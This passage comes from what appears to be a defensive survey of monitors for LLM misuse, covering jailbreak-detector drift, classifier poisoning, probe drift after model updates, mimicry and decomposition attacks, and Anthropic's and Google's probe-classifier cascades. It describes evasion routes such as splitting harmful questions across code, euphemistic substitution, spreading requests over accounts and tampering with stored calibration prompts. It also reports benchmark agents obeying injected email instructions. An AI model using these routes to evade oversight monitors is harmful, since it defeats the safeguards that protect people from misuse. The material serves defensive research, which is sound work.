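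The right retraining interval depends on how good the first detector is. With a month of initial labels, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining in the final month of the data. With a week of initial labels, weekly retraining detected 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and monthly retraining detected 95.6%. Retraining every two months detected 95.5%, the same as no retraining.

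A fixed schedule also helps little when attacks change suddenly. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that tracks the stream of incoming attacks as a whole and signals when the stream has changed enough to justify recalibration.

### Finding attacks by their effect

*JailbreaksOverTime* adds an active monitor to catch attacks that the detector mislabels. This is the scheme mentioned earlier, which tries a suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm. The monitor starts with conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer. A language model separates the original request from the surrounding text, and the monitor replaces that request with each of the ten in turn. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

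Counting types of harm keeps the monitor from mistaking a single-purpose jailbreak for a general-purpose one. A long story written to obtain one forbidden answer may produce that answer whatever request the monitor inserts. All ten answers would be harmful, but the monitor would count only one type of harm.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the active monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the self-trained detector. It did much better than that detector on attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that do not appear in the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the active monitor caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. A detector that loses accuracy slowly on familiar jailbreaks can thus be out of date as soon as a different method appears.

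The active monitor raises too many false alarms to be used to retrain a detector automatically. On a large service, it would also raise far more alarms than people could read. Reviewers could group similar prompts and look at the largest groups first, since a jailbreak that spreads will turn up in many conversations.

### Fifteen new threats in two months

More recent evidence than the 2023 jailbreaks comes from the Chinese company Sangfor, which makes a commercial guardrail, a separate model that screens prompts and answers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 new kinds of threat needed to be added to the guardrail between April and June 2026. Sangfor's security team had previously managed three or four a month, and at that rate it would have fallen well behind.

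The paper gives results for six of the threats. The version Sangfor released in March caught 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and flagged 17.8% of the harmless prompts in the same test. On prompts that used role-play, it caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. An outdated guardrail can therefore block too much as well as miss attacks. After retraining, Sangfor's guardrail caught 98.9% of the harmful prompts in the gambling test and 97.7% in the role-play test, and flagged less than 2% of the harmless ones.

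Ming and colleagues chose threats that the guardrail handled badly, so their results do not show how quickly it was going out of date on average. They do show that general benchmarks can miss such weaknesses. The March version had F1 scores between 77 and 94 on six of these benchmarks, but only 21.6 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty.

Three of the six threats were topics that the guardrail had never been trained to flag, and the requests were worded in ordinary ways. A bank, for example, may notice that its chatbot is helping people gamble and ask for those requests to be blocked. A monitor can therefore go out of date because customers or regulators want it to catch something new. Self-training cannot solve this, because the old monitor will label the newly forbidden requests as harmless.

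To find such topics, Sangfor's system embeds each conversation and measures its average distance from the ten nearest training examples. It groups the most unusual conversations and sends any group of at least 30 to the security team. The team decides whether the group reflects a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. This is close to the role suggested earlier for anomaly detection.

Once the team confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the system retrains the guardrail. For gambling, the harmless examples include requests for advice on avoiding it, so the guardrail cannot simply learn to flag the topic. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats. The other was an attack in a language with little training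 data, which the system passed to the security team after failing on it twice.

### Quick rules and slower models

Even a day may be too long to wait for an updated monitor if a jailbreak is spreading quickly. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco borrows a solution from malware defence. It first writes a simple rule for the new attack, then trains a better detector while the rule is in use.

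The work begins with threat intelligence, the collection of news about attacks. Every night, software gathers new research papers, security blogs and reports of vulnerabilities. It then calculates a priority for each item:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

Here T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the models it affects, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy the attack is to carry out and defend against. The maximum is 5. An item with T = 5, M = 4, S = 2 and E = 4 scores about 3.7. High-scoring items go to an analyst, who reviews a draft report written by a language model.

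If the attack has recognisable wording, the analyst writes a rule in YARA, a tool for describing malware by patterns in its text. Such a rule works well against a jailbreak template that people copy, though rewording may defeat it. An important advantage is that the team can easily predict a new rule's effect by running it on stored prompts and seeing which additional ones it would block.

Meanwhile, another program applies the new technique to a collection of harmful requests to produce training data. A new model takes days or weeks to release, because retraining can change how it classifies prompts unrelated to the attack. Cisco first runs the new version in shadow mode, scoring traffic without blocking it. Cisco then moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong. Swanda and colleagues point to past updates by security companies that broke customers'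 systems by causing too many false positives.

The labels must also be very accurate. If 0.5% of the prompts labelled harmless are really attacks, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the operator cannot check whether it meets a target of 0.1%. Cisco therefore combines labels from people, signatures and several language models.

The paper explains the process well but gives no figures for its speed or accuracy, so it is better evidence of good practice than of results. Sangfor's figures are more informative about speed, though they too come from the company that makes the product. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates part of this work with a guardrail that periodically searches for new jailbreak papers and updates itself.

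### When normal use changes

Early intrusion detection systems already dealt with changes in normal use by updating their profiles. Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, describe a system that did this every night. Before adding the day's activity to a user's profile, it reduced the weight of all the older data so that the weight halved every 30 days. After d days, the remaining weight is

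2^(−d/30)

so data from 90 days ago count for an eighth as much as new data. An employee who changes jobs may set off alarms at first, but after a month about half of the profile will reflect the new job.

An operator can do something similar for a conversation monitor by replacing old harmless examples with recent ones and recalculating the threshold. Otherwise, the monitor may raise too many false alarms, as it can when its threshold was set using a different dataset.

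### Teaching a detector to accept attacks

A detector that keeps learning can also learn to accept bad behaviour. Suppose a simple detector tracks how much data an employee downloads each day. Its profile is a running average with the same 30-day half-life, so each new day gets a weight of

α = 1 − 2^(−1/30) ≈ 0.023

The detector raises an alarm if a day's downloads exceed 1.5 times the profile. An employee who suddenly doubles his downloads sets it off. But if he increases them by a constant share g every day, the ratio of his downloads to the profile never rises above

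1 + g/α

If an employee increases his downloads by 1% a day, the ratio of each day's downloads to his profile never rises above 1.44, so the alarm never sounds. After a year, he is downloading about 38 times as much as at the start. A longer half-life for the profile would catch him, but the detector would then take longer to adjust to a legitimate change of job. The security team could also keep a copy of his original profile and compare his downloads with that, in which case they would pass the alarm threshold after 41 days.

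*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this problem, known as poisoning, in a detector of unusual network traffic and developed a defence. The risk remains for jailbreak classifiers that update quickly. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious examples could seriously damage such a classifier even if they made up only 1% of its training data. Self-training succeeded in *JailbreaksOverTime*, but the study did not include attackers who were trying to mislead the detector, so it does not show that self-training can withstand poisoning.

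One safeguard is to have a person confirm each new threat before the system learns from it, which Ming and colleagues require partly to make poisoning harder. But people can miss subtle tampering. *SAGE* (2026) reports that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples in which the attacker had altered the content slightly and left the label correct.

Operators can also test each new version on data held back from training. Sangfor's system blocks the automatic release of a version if its F1 score on any earlier threat has fallen by more than five points. Such a test can reveal damage only on the kinds of cases it contains, and the held-back data must also be protected from poisoning. According to *SAGE*, defences that compare new data with a supposedly clean set collapse even when less than 1% of that set is poisoned.

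If a bad update gets through anyway, the operator can return to an earlier version. Sangfor makes this easier by training every version from the same original model, so the next version isn't built on the abandoned one. But if the team discovers the poisoning only months later, it also has to find the bad examples and remove them from the accumulated training data.

### When the model changes

An activation probe can also go out of date when the model it monitors is updated, because the numbers it reads come from that model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and then tested the same probes on updated versions. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.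 Performance fell most for probes that detect personal information and least for those that predict whether the model would refuse.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. The models therefore still contained the relevant information, but in a different direction from the one the old probe used.

AUROC can also stay almost the same while the false positive rate changes a lot. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, AUROC does not change, because harmful prompts still outrank harmless ones just as often. But the old threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

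Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found changes of this size in real models. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept both fixed while they replaced the model. These were the two most extreme cases:

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
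|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 95% fewer | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The 18 cases fall into two groups of nine. Nearly all the cases in the first group were updates from a base model to a chat model, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. Companies are more likely to replace one chat model with another, as in most of the second group. In that group, the rate at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much the kind of update matters. None of the 18 cases would count as a failure by Duan's criteria, which are based only on AUROC.

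The false positive rate is easy to repair. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and resets the threshold. In the first group, this brought the average rate to within 2% of its target, but it did not always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update. The operator also needs labelled harmful prompts to discover such a loss. The stored harmless prompts must be protected from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten out of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

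A completely different model generally needs a new probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tests ways to avoid this by moving an existing probe to the new model using only unlabelled text. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe moved from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion had an AUROC of 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained directly on the larger model. Moving a probe from the larger model to the smaller one worked little better than chance. The test also used exam questions, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse. An embedding monitor avoids the problem because its embedding model can stay the same when the company replaces the chatbot's model.

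## Can an attacker look normal to the monitor?

Even an up-to-date monitor can miss a mimicry attack, which the attacker has shaped to look like normal activity. Unlike poisoning, which changes what a monitor learns, mimicry stays within what the monitor already accepts.

### When mimicry is possible

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, stated the condition with two sets. Let A be the set of activities that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M the set of activities that would achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible if and only if the two sets overlap:

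A ∩ M ≠ ∅

Suppose there are ten possible activities, numbered 1 to 10. Activities 8, 9 and 10 would achieve the attacker's goal, and the others are harmless. If the detector accepts 1 to 8, then A ∩ M = {8}, so mimicry is possible. If 99 attackers in 100 happen to choose 9 or 10, the detector still has a detection rate of 99%, but an attacker who knows about 8 will escape every time. The detection rate covers only attacks that people have tried, so a high rate doesn't show that the detector catches every route to the goal.

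Wagner and Soto found that an attacker could rework a known attack so that pH, a successor to Forrest and colleagues' system-call detector, would accept it as normal. They studied one attack on one program and never ran the reworked attack against a protected machine. As they acknowledged, this shows that the risk exists but not how large it is.

The operator in the example could remove the overlap by accepting only activities 1 to 6, but the detector would then raise an alarm at 7, which is harmless. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, made this trade-off their main reply to the work on mimicry. They argued that designers who focused on resisting mimicry had produced detectors that needed more training and raised more false alarms, or that missed other kinds of attack altogether. They also pointed out that only one of the attacks in Forrest and colleagues'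 original experiments could reasonably have become a mimicry attack. Somayaji had helped build pH, so he had a stake in the argument. But the trade-off is real, and a detector that raises too many false alarms to be usable does not stop mimics either.

### What the defender can change

The trade-off holds only for a fixed set of observations. If activities 7 and 8 look identical in the detector's records, it has to accept both or flag both, unless it starts recording something on which they differ. Wagner and Soto therefore advised designers to record more about each system call, including its arguments and whether it succeeded. A detector that records only that a program opened a file cannot distinguish a harmless file from the list of passwords. Similarly, a monitor for an email agent should check who will receive a message and what is attached, because the harm depends on these more than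 on the wording.

Wagner and Soto also thought defenders should assume the attacker knows how the detector works. A detector that runs at many sites is hard to keep secret, and the program it monitors behaves much the same everywhere, so an attacker can fairly easily guess even the detector's profile of normal behaviour. A chatbot company can keep its monitor on its own servers, which makes secrecy easier. But every visible refusal or ban reveals a little about what the monitor accepts, and former employees or published papers may reveal more.

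Testers should therefore know the design too. The automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues used got no feedback from their probe. By contrast, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave six testers full access to the scores of their own monitor. The testers attacked successive versions for two months, and their results led to changes in the design.

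Finally, the defender can keep state, which is information from earlier activity that the monitor uses to judge later activity. Without state, a monitor cannot connect the pieces of a decomposition attack.

### How many attackers adapt?

Wagner and Soto expected attackers to build ways around a detector into their scripts once it became common enough. Many attacks come from scripts that one person writes and many others run, so everyone who runs the script benefits from the workaround without understanding how it works. The attack script they examined already included a standard step against one widely used protection, whether or not the target had it.

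Sommer and Paxson accepted that evasion was a serious problem in principle but gave it a lower priority. Exploiting the weaknesses of a particular machine learning system takes time and expertise, and most attackers do not care which site they break into, so they can avoid a site with a good detector and attack another. Sommer and Paxson therefore argued that the risk of a tailored attack is small in many environments, and that defenders should deal with false alarms and the other problems first.

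Some of these difficulties are different for someone misusing a chatbot. Rewording a request is easier than rewriting an attack program, and the chatbot answers in seconds. A misuser who wants the most capable model also has few alternatives, though one who would accept a less capable model can run an open model privately.

The public evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from Google's accounts of how hackers use its Gemini models. In January 2025, according to TechTarget, Google's researchers had seen no "original or persistent attempts" at prompt attacks, though Computer Weekly reports that they had found a "handful" of low-effort experiments with publicly known jailbreak prompts. Later that year, Google described someone who changed approach after a refusal, got help, and kept using the new approach for several weeks. Google disabled the resources behind the activity and used the case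 to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still reported no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups. But it also described an "underground jailbreak ecosystem", with malicious services appearing in illicit marketplaces. This is close to what Wagner and Soto predicted, since customers of such services don't need the skill to get around a safeguard themselves. By May, Google was describing a move towards industrial-scale use of AI models, which would make it worthwhile to put more effort into evasion.

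A company can describe only the misuse it has found, so an attacker who looked normal enough to go unnoticed would not appear in these reports. The reports also deal mostly with attempts to get past the model's refusals, which a separate monitor might still catch even when the model doesn't refuse.

For now, Sommer and Paxson's description probably fits most people who misuse chatbots, while Wagner and Soto's explains how a successful method reaches them. Most of the jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* used templates that anyone could copy from a website. A monitor that catches copied attacks is very useful, but we can learn little from its average detection rate about how well it catches other attacks. Suppose 990 of 1,000 misusers copy known attacks and the monitor catches 95% of them, while the other ten tailor their attacks and all escape detection. The monitor still catches 94% of misusers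 overall. If those ten are also the most capable, they could do a large share of the harm.

### What an embedding leaves out

An embedding records what a text resembles, but harm can depend on why someone wants the answer. Suppose two people use the same words to ask for a list of a company's finance staff. One wants to invite the staff to a conference, and the other wants to impersonate their manager. The two requests have the same embedding and get the same score, so no threshold or extra training data can separate them. Splitting the text into smaller pieces helps when a single vector has lost detail, but it doesn't help here because the pieces are identical too. The monitor needs evidence from outside the request, such as the rest of the conversation.

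The requests in a decomposition attack pose a similar problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared the pieces of harmful questions with ordinary jailbreaks. In a two-dimensional plot of a language model's activations, the jailbreaks lay near questions that models refuse, while the pieces mostly lay near questions that models readily answer. A version of Llama Guard had an AUROC of 0.71 on the jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces. Training it on a fifth of the prompts from each kind of attack raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

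Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the study's labels, which count every piece of a refused question as unsafe, even if the piece is a harmless question on its own. A monitor that reads such pieces one at a time may have nothing to detect, so even a perfect monitor might score poorly.

The same study also judged users instead of single requests. For each user, the monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests, however old they were, and a language model judged them together. This raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard, which is smaller and specially trained. Keeping past requests seems to help most when the model can relate them to each other. False alarms were still a problem when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful.

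### Judging the agent's actions

When the model is an agent, its own actions are another source of evidence. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark that tests how much this evidence helps. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of interactions between a user, an agent and its tools, including harmless ones for comparison. The harmful transcripts involve either a decomposition attack by the user or an indirect prompt injection, for example in an email.

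Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, all of them text monitors. Some judged the content of the conversation, while others judged what the agent was doing. These are four of the results with Gemma 4, a language model from Google, as the monitor:

| What the monitor read and judged | AUROC, decomposition | AUROC, injection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, judging content | 0.960 | 0.521 |
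| Whole conversation, judging the agent's action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Selected quotations, judging the agent's action | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| Current message only, judging the agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |

The change from content to action barely affected the results on decomposition attacks, but it made a very large difference on injections, because even the harmless injection transcripts contain a malicious instruction. The agent obeys the instruction in the harmful transcripts, and in the harmless ones it refuses and finishes the user's task. A monitor that reacts to the instruction will therefore flag both. The content monitor in the first row could not flag anything without flagging at least 63% of the harmless transcripts.

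Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the operator wants. A security team may want to know about an injection that failed. But if the operator stops the agent at every alarm, anyone who can send it a malicious email can interrupt its work, even when the agent would have ignored the instruction.

Monitors told to judge actions evidently still responded partly to how harmful the conversation sounded. The benchmark includes 1,644 copies of decomposition transcripts that end with the agent refusing to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, these monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts on most of the models tested.

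### Finding the moment of harm

Most tests ask only whether a monitor flags a harmful transcript. Pramod and colleagues also asked when. They labelled a *harm window* in each harmful transcript, which runs from E, the agent's first commitment to anything harmful, to X, the action that carries out the attacker's goal. If t is the position of the monitor's first flag, the monitor gets credit only when

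E ≤ t ≤ X

In the phishing example from the start of the report, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 20 would count towards the ordinary detection rate, but not as timely. The ordinary detection rate is the sum of the shares for early, timely and late flags.

With false positives limited to 10%, most of the monitors detected 78% to 96% of decomposition attacks, but the share with a first flag inside the window was only 14% to 50%. Even these shares are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each threshold for the best timing on the test data. Setting the threshold beforehand lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average. On injections, the monitor that read the whole conversation and judged actions placed its first flag inside the window 95% of the time, although the typical window was only two messages long, compared with ten for decomposition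 attacks. An injected instruction and the harmful action usually come close together, so the start of the harm is much easier to identify.

Almost all the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. An early flag may be useful for putting a conversation in a reviewer's queue, but it is a much weaker reason to stop an agent, because the user may not yet have asked for anything harmful.

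The exact start of the harm is also uncertain. Language models, not people, labeled the first harmful step, and two of them agreed on the exact message in only 67.5% of 40 transcripts. A single model also wrote all the agents' replies and simulated all the tools. More importantly for mimicry, nobody designed these attacks to defeat the monitors, so a good score is little evidence of how a monitor would do against an attacker who had studied it.

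### Harm spread over several accounts

A monitor that follows one conversation, or even one user, will miss the connection between pieces of an attack that arrive through different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built their monitor for this case. An ordinary text monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then embeds the request and clusters it with similar requests from other accounts. If a cluster collects enough suspicious requests, or a single request is suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the cluster together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

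Resemblance between embeddings is weak evidence that a request is harmful, but it is a reasonable way to find requests that may be related. The language model can then judge them as a group. Because the model reads only a small share of the traffic, the system added negligible delay for about 99% of requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Attacks caught, ordinary monitor | Attacks caught, with clustering |
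|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% | 81.1% to 87.2% |
| 100 | 55% | 65.8% |

In the second row, both monitors flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. In the first, the ordinary monitor flagged 2.7%, and the clustering system flagged between 2.4% and 3.1%, depending on its settings. The improvement is worthwhile, but Brown and colleagues report that it narrows as harmless traffic grows. Even the second row assumes far more misuse than a large public service is likely to have. On the invented chatbot, a false positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 150,000 false alarms a day.

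The tests with human attackers were more encouraging. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to get past it reused variants of the same attack, even when they switched accounts. Adapting to a monitor usually takes several attempts, and a monitor with memory can learn from the failed ones. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory helps only if the service can tell which requests belong together.

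## Which design practices have lasted?

Some ways of building intrusion detectors are twenty or thirty years old and now appear in conversation monitors. Two of them have measured results on conversations. One is combining different kinds of detectors, and the other is running a check that takes little compute before one that takes more. The rest are supported mainly by long use. They include narrow scope, policies that staff can change without rebuilding the detector, shared descriptions of attacks, searchable logs, and limits on what the monitored system can do.

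### Combining unlike detectors

A detector at the edge of a network picks up attempted attacks all day, and most of them fail. An analyst needs to know which machines attackers have taken over. *BotHunter*, by Gu, Porras and colleagues, describes a 2007 system that identifies these machines by combining different kinds of alarm about each one. It looks for bots, programs that infect a computer and then take orders from a remote server.

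A bot infection can leave up to five traces. Someone outside scans the machine and then attacks it. The machine then downloads the rest of the bot, contacts a remote server and scans for new victims. BotHunter collects these traces with Snort signatures and two anomaly detectors. It reports an infection if it finds an incoming attack and at least one of the three later traces, or two of the later traces without the attack. It applies this rule with a score in which each later trace counts for 0.34, an attack that matches a signature for 0.28, and an incoming scan for 0.09.

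On a busy university network, the sensors raised about 2.56 million warnings in four months. BotHunter reduced these to 98 reports, fewer than one a day. Gu and colleagues cautiously count all 98 as false alarms. Sixty came from ordinary use of a file server and a mail server, and a few exceptions could have removed them. On a separate network of deliberately vulnerable machines, BotHunter detected 1,920 of 2,019 real infections, or 95.1%, and most of the misses were due to corrupted recordings. However, the infections were rather similar, and a bot could escape detection by staying quiet until earlier warnings expired.

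Each sensor was poor on its own, but their errors on harmless traffic rarely coincided. In another test, BotHunter raised one false report in ten days, when a large file transfer containing bytes that looked like an attack coincided with the download of a Windows program.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests the same idea on about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks. An activation probe combined with a small text classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and did better than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but the probe and classifier did nearly as well with equal weights. The gain probably comes from the lower correlation between their scores. However, both score the same conversation, whereas BotHunter's sensors watched different events. A monitor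 that combined a conversation's score with the agent's actions or the account's history would be closer to BotHunter's design.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Bro* describes a network monitor that Paxson began in 1995 and that is now called Zeek. It had to keep up with a link carrying up to 100 million bits a second, because any packet it dropped might have revealed an attack. Paxson therefore built it in layers. The lowest handle the most data and do the least work on each item, and each higher layer receives less data and can examine it more closely. For many connections, the monitor keeps only the packets that open and close them, about four per connection. These are enough to show who connected to whom, when, for how long, and how much data they exchanged.

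A cascade of conversation monitors saves money in the same way. If the first stage costs c₁ per conversation and sends a share e to a second stage that costs c₂, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e·c₂

Anthropic's results show how much the first term matters. In one version of its monitor, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of what it was. Both results agree with the savings reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

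A probe needs almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

### The cascade that guards Claude

The current version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows. A linear probe scores each exchange while the model is writing its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as well. The final score combines the two:

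z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

If z is too high, the system refuses. The probe can therefore clear an exchange by itself but cannot refuse one without the second stage, and its evidence still counts toward the decision after that stage has read the text.

Both stages evaluate the reply together with the request. Anthropic's previous system used separate classifiers for requests and replies, and attackers exploited the separation. Some split a harmful question across functions in a program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that wasn't given the request. A classifier given both is more likely to detect the substitution.

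Anthropic paid people to attack four versions. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
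| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

These classifiers now need much less computing. When Anthropic first described them in 2025, they added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the previous system in the table added about the same amount, the newest would add less than 1%. The newest system flagged about 0.05% of all traffic, so its false positive rate can be at most about that, but this is slightly higher than the text cascade's rate.

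The gain in security is less certain than the table suggests, because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the newest system were as easy to break as the text cascade, testers would find about 1.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average. If the attempts were also independent, testers would find one or none nearly half the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak, one that gets answers to all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the newest system. That is encouraging, but testers in the paid programme also failed to find a fully effective one for the text cascade, and experts outside the programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

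Paxson assumed that attackers would eventually learn how his monitor worked and try to overload it. Someone could similarly overload a cascade by sending many borderline requests to its compute-intensive second stage. An operator needs to decide in advance what happens to conversations that the second stage cannot process in time.

### The cascade for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a similar design from Google DeepMind that checks prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe reads one of the model's middle layers and gives each token a value. It then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short harmful passage still stands out in a very long prompt. The probe missed 3% of attacks hidden in long prompts, compared with 99% for a simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt. The researchers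 trained it only on short prompts. Training another probe directly on long ones took 22 times as much compute and worked only slightly better.

The cascade has two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A language model classifies the prompts in between. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can therefore flag a prompt without a further check.

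The cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to its second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, presumably at a setting that sends on fewer prompts. The error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the reduction in error.

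These are the results for the two classifiers used separately:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
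| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and Flash are worth combining because they have different strengths. The probe raises fewer false alarms on harmless security questions, while Flash is better at detecting attacks that develop over a conversation or are hidden in a story. Neither is accurate enough to act alone on a large service. With a false alarm rate of 0.7%, the probe would raise about 70,000 false alarms a day on the hypothetical chatbot described earlier.

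Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. But according to the paper, its methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### Can the first stage run without a GPU?

A company that uses someone else's model usually cannot read the model's activations, so it cannot use a probe. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper three-stage cascade. The first stage is a list of text patterns. The second is a classifier that counts words and short strings of characters and runs on ordinary processors. The third is Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a GPU. A stage passes a prompt on only if the prompt's score is within 0.15 of 0.5, where doubt is greatest.

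The estimated cost per million prompts was $0.17 for the cheapest word-counting classifier, $2.77 for the most accurate one, $6.80 for Mamba, and $13.54 for a language model with 2 billion parameters. The estimates for the GPU models are probably too high, because they are based on each prompt using a whole machine, although a GPU can process many prompts at once.

On prompts from the same sources as its training data, the best word-counting classifier was almost as good as the language model, with an F1 of 0.968 against 0.974. When the researchers disguised the prompts by swapping letters for digits, misspelling words and inserting invisible characters, the classifier was much better than the language model, at 0.948 against 0.687. But it detected only 26% of attacks from five unfamiliar sources.

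The cascade did little to correct this. The second stage classified 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless with such high confidence that they never reached Mamba. A cascade passes on only the cases that the earlier detector classifies with low confidence, so it can't correct that detector's confident errors. The full cascade had an F1 of 0.573 on these prompts, while Mamba alone had 0.981. Mamba's score is less impressive than it looks, because the test contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. Its precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about 40 of the harmless prompts.

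The first stage also worsened detection. On familiar sources, putting the list of patterns in front of the best word-counting classifier cut the average delay from 49 to 32 milliseconds but lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. Adding Mamba raised F1 only to 0.911. The patterns alone classified 18% of prompts, and no later stage could correct those decisions.

The design is still attractive for a small company with predictable traffic. The operator can find out what the first stages are missing by sending a random sample of the prompts those stages accept to the most accurate detector available. This costs little, and Anthropic's and Google's cascades could use the same check.

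### Narrow scope

Sommer and Paxson advised designers to define narrowly what a detector should find. "Abnormal traffic" covers too much for anyone to collect good examples of it or to say what an alarm means. A narrow definition makes both easier, and it also helps the designer identify which harmless activity the detector is likely to confuse with its target.

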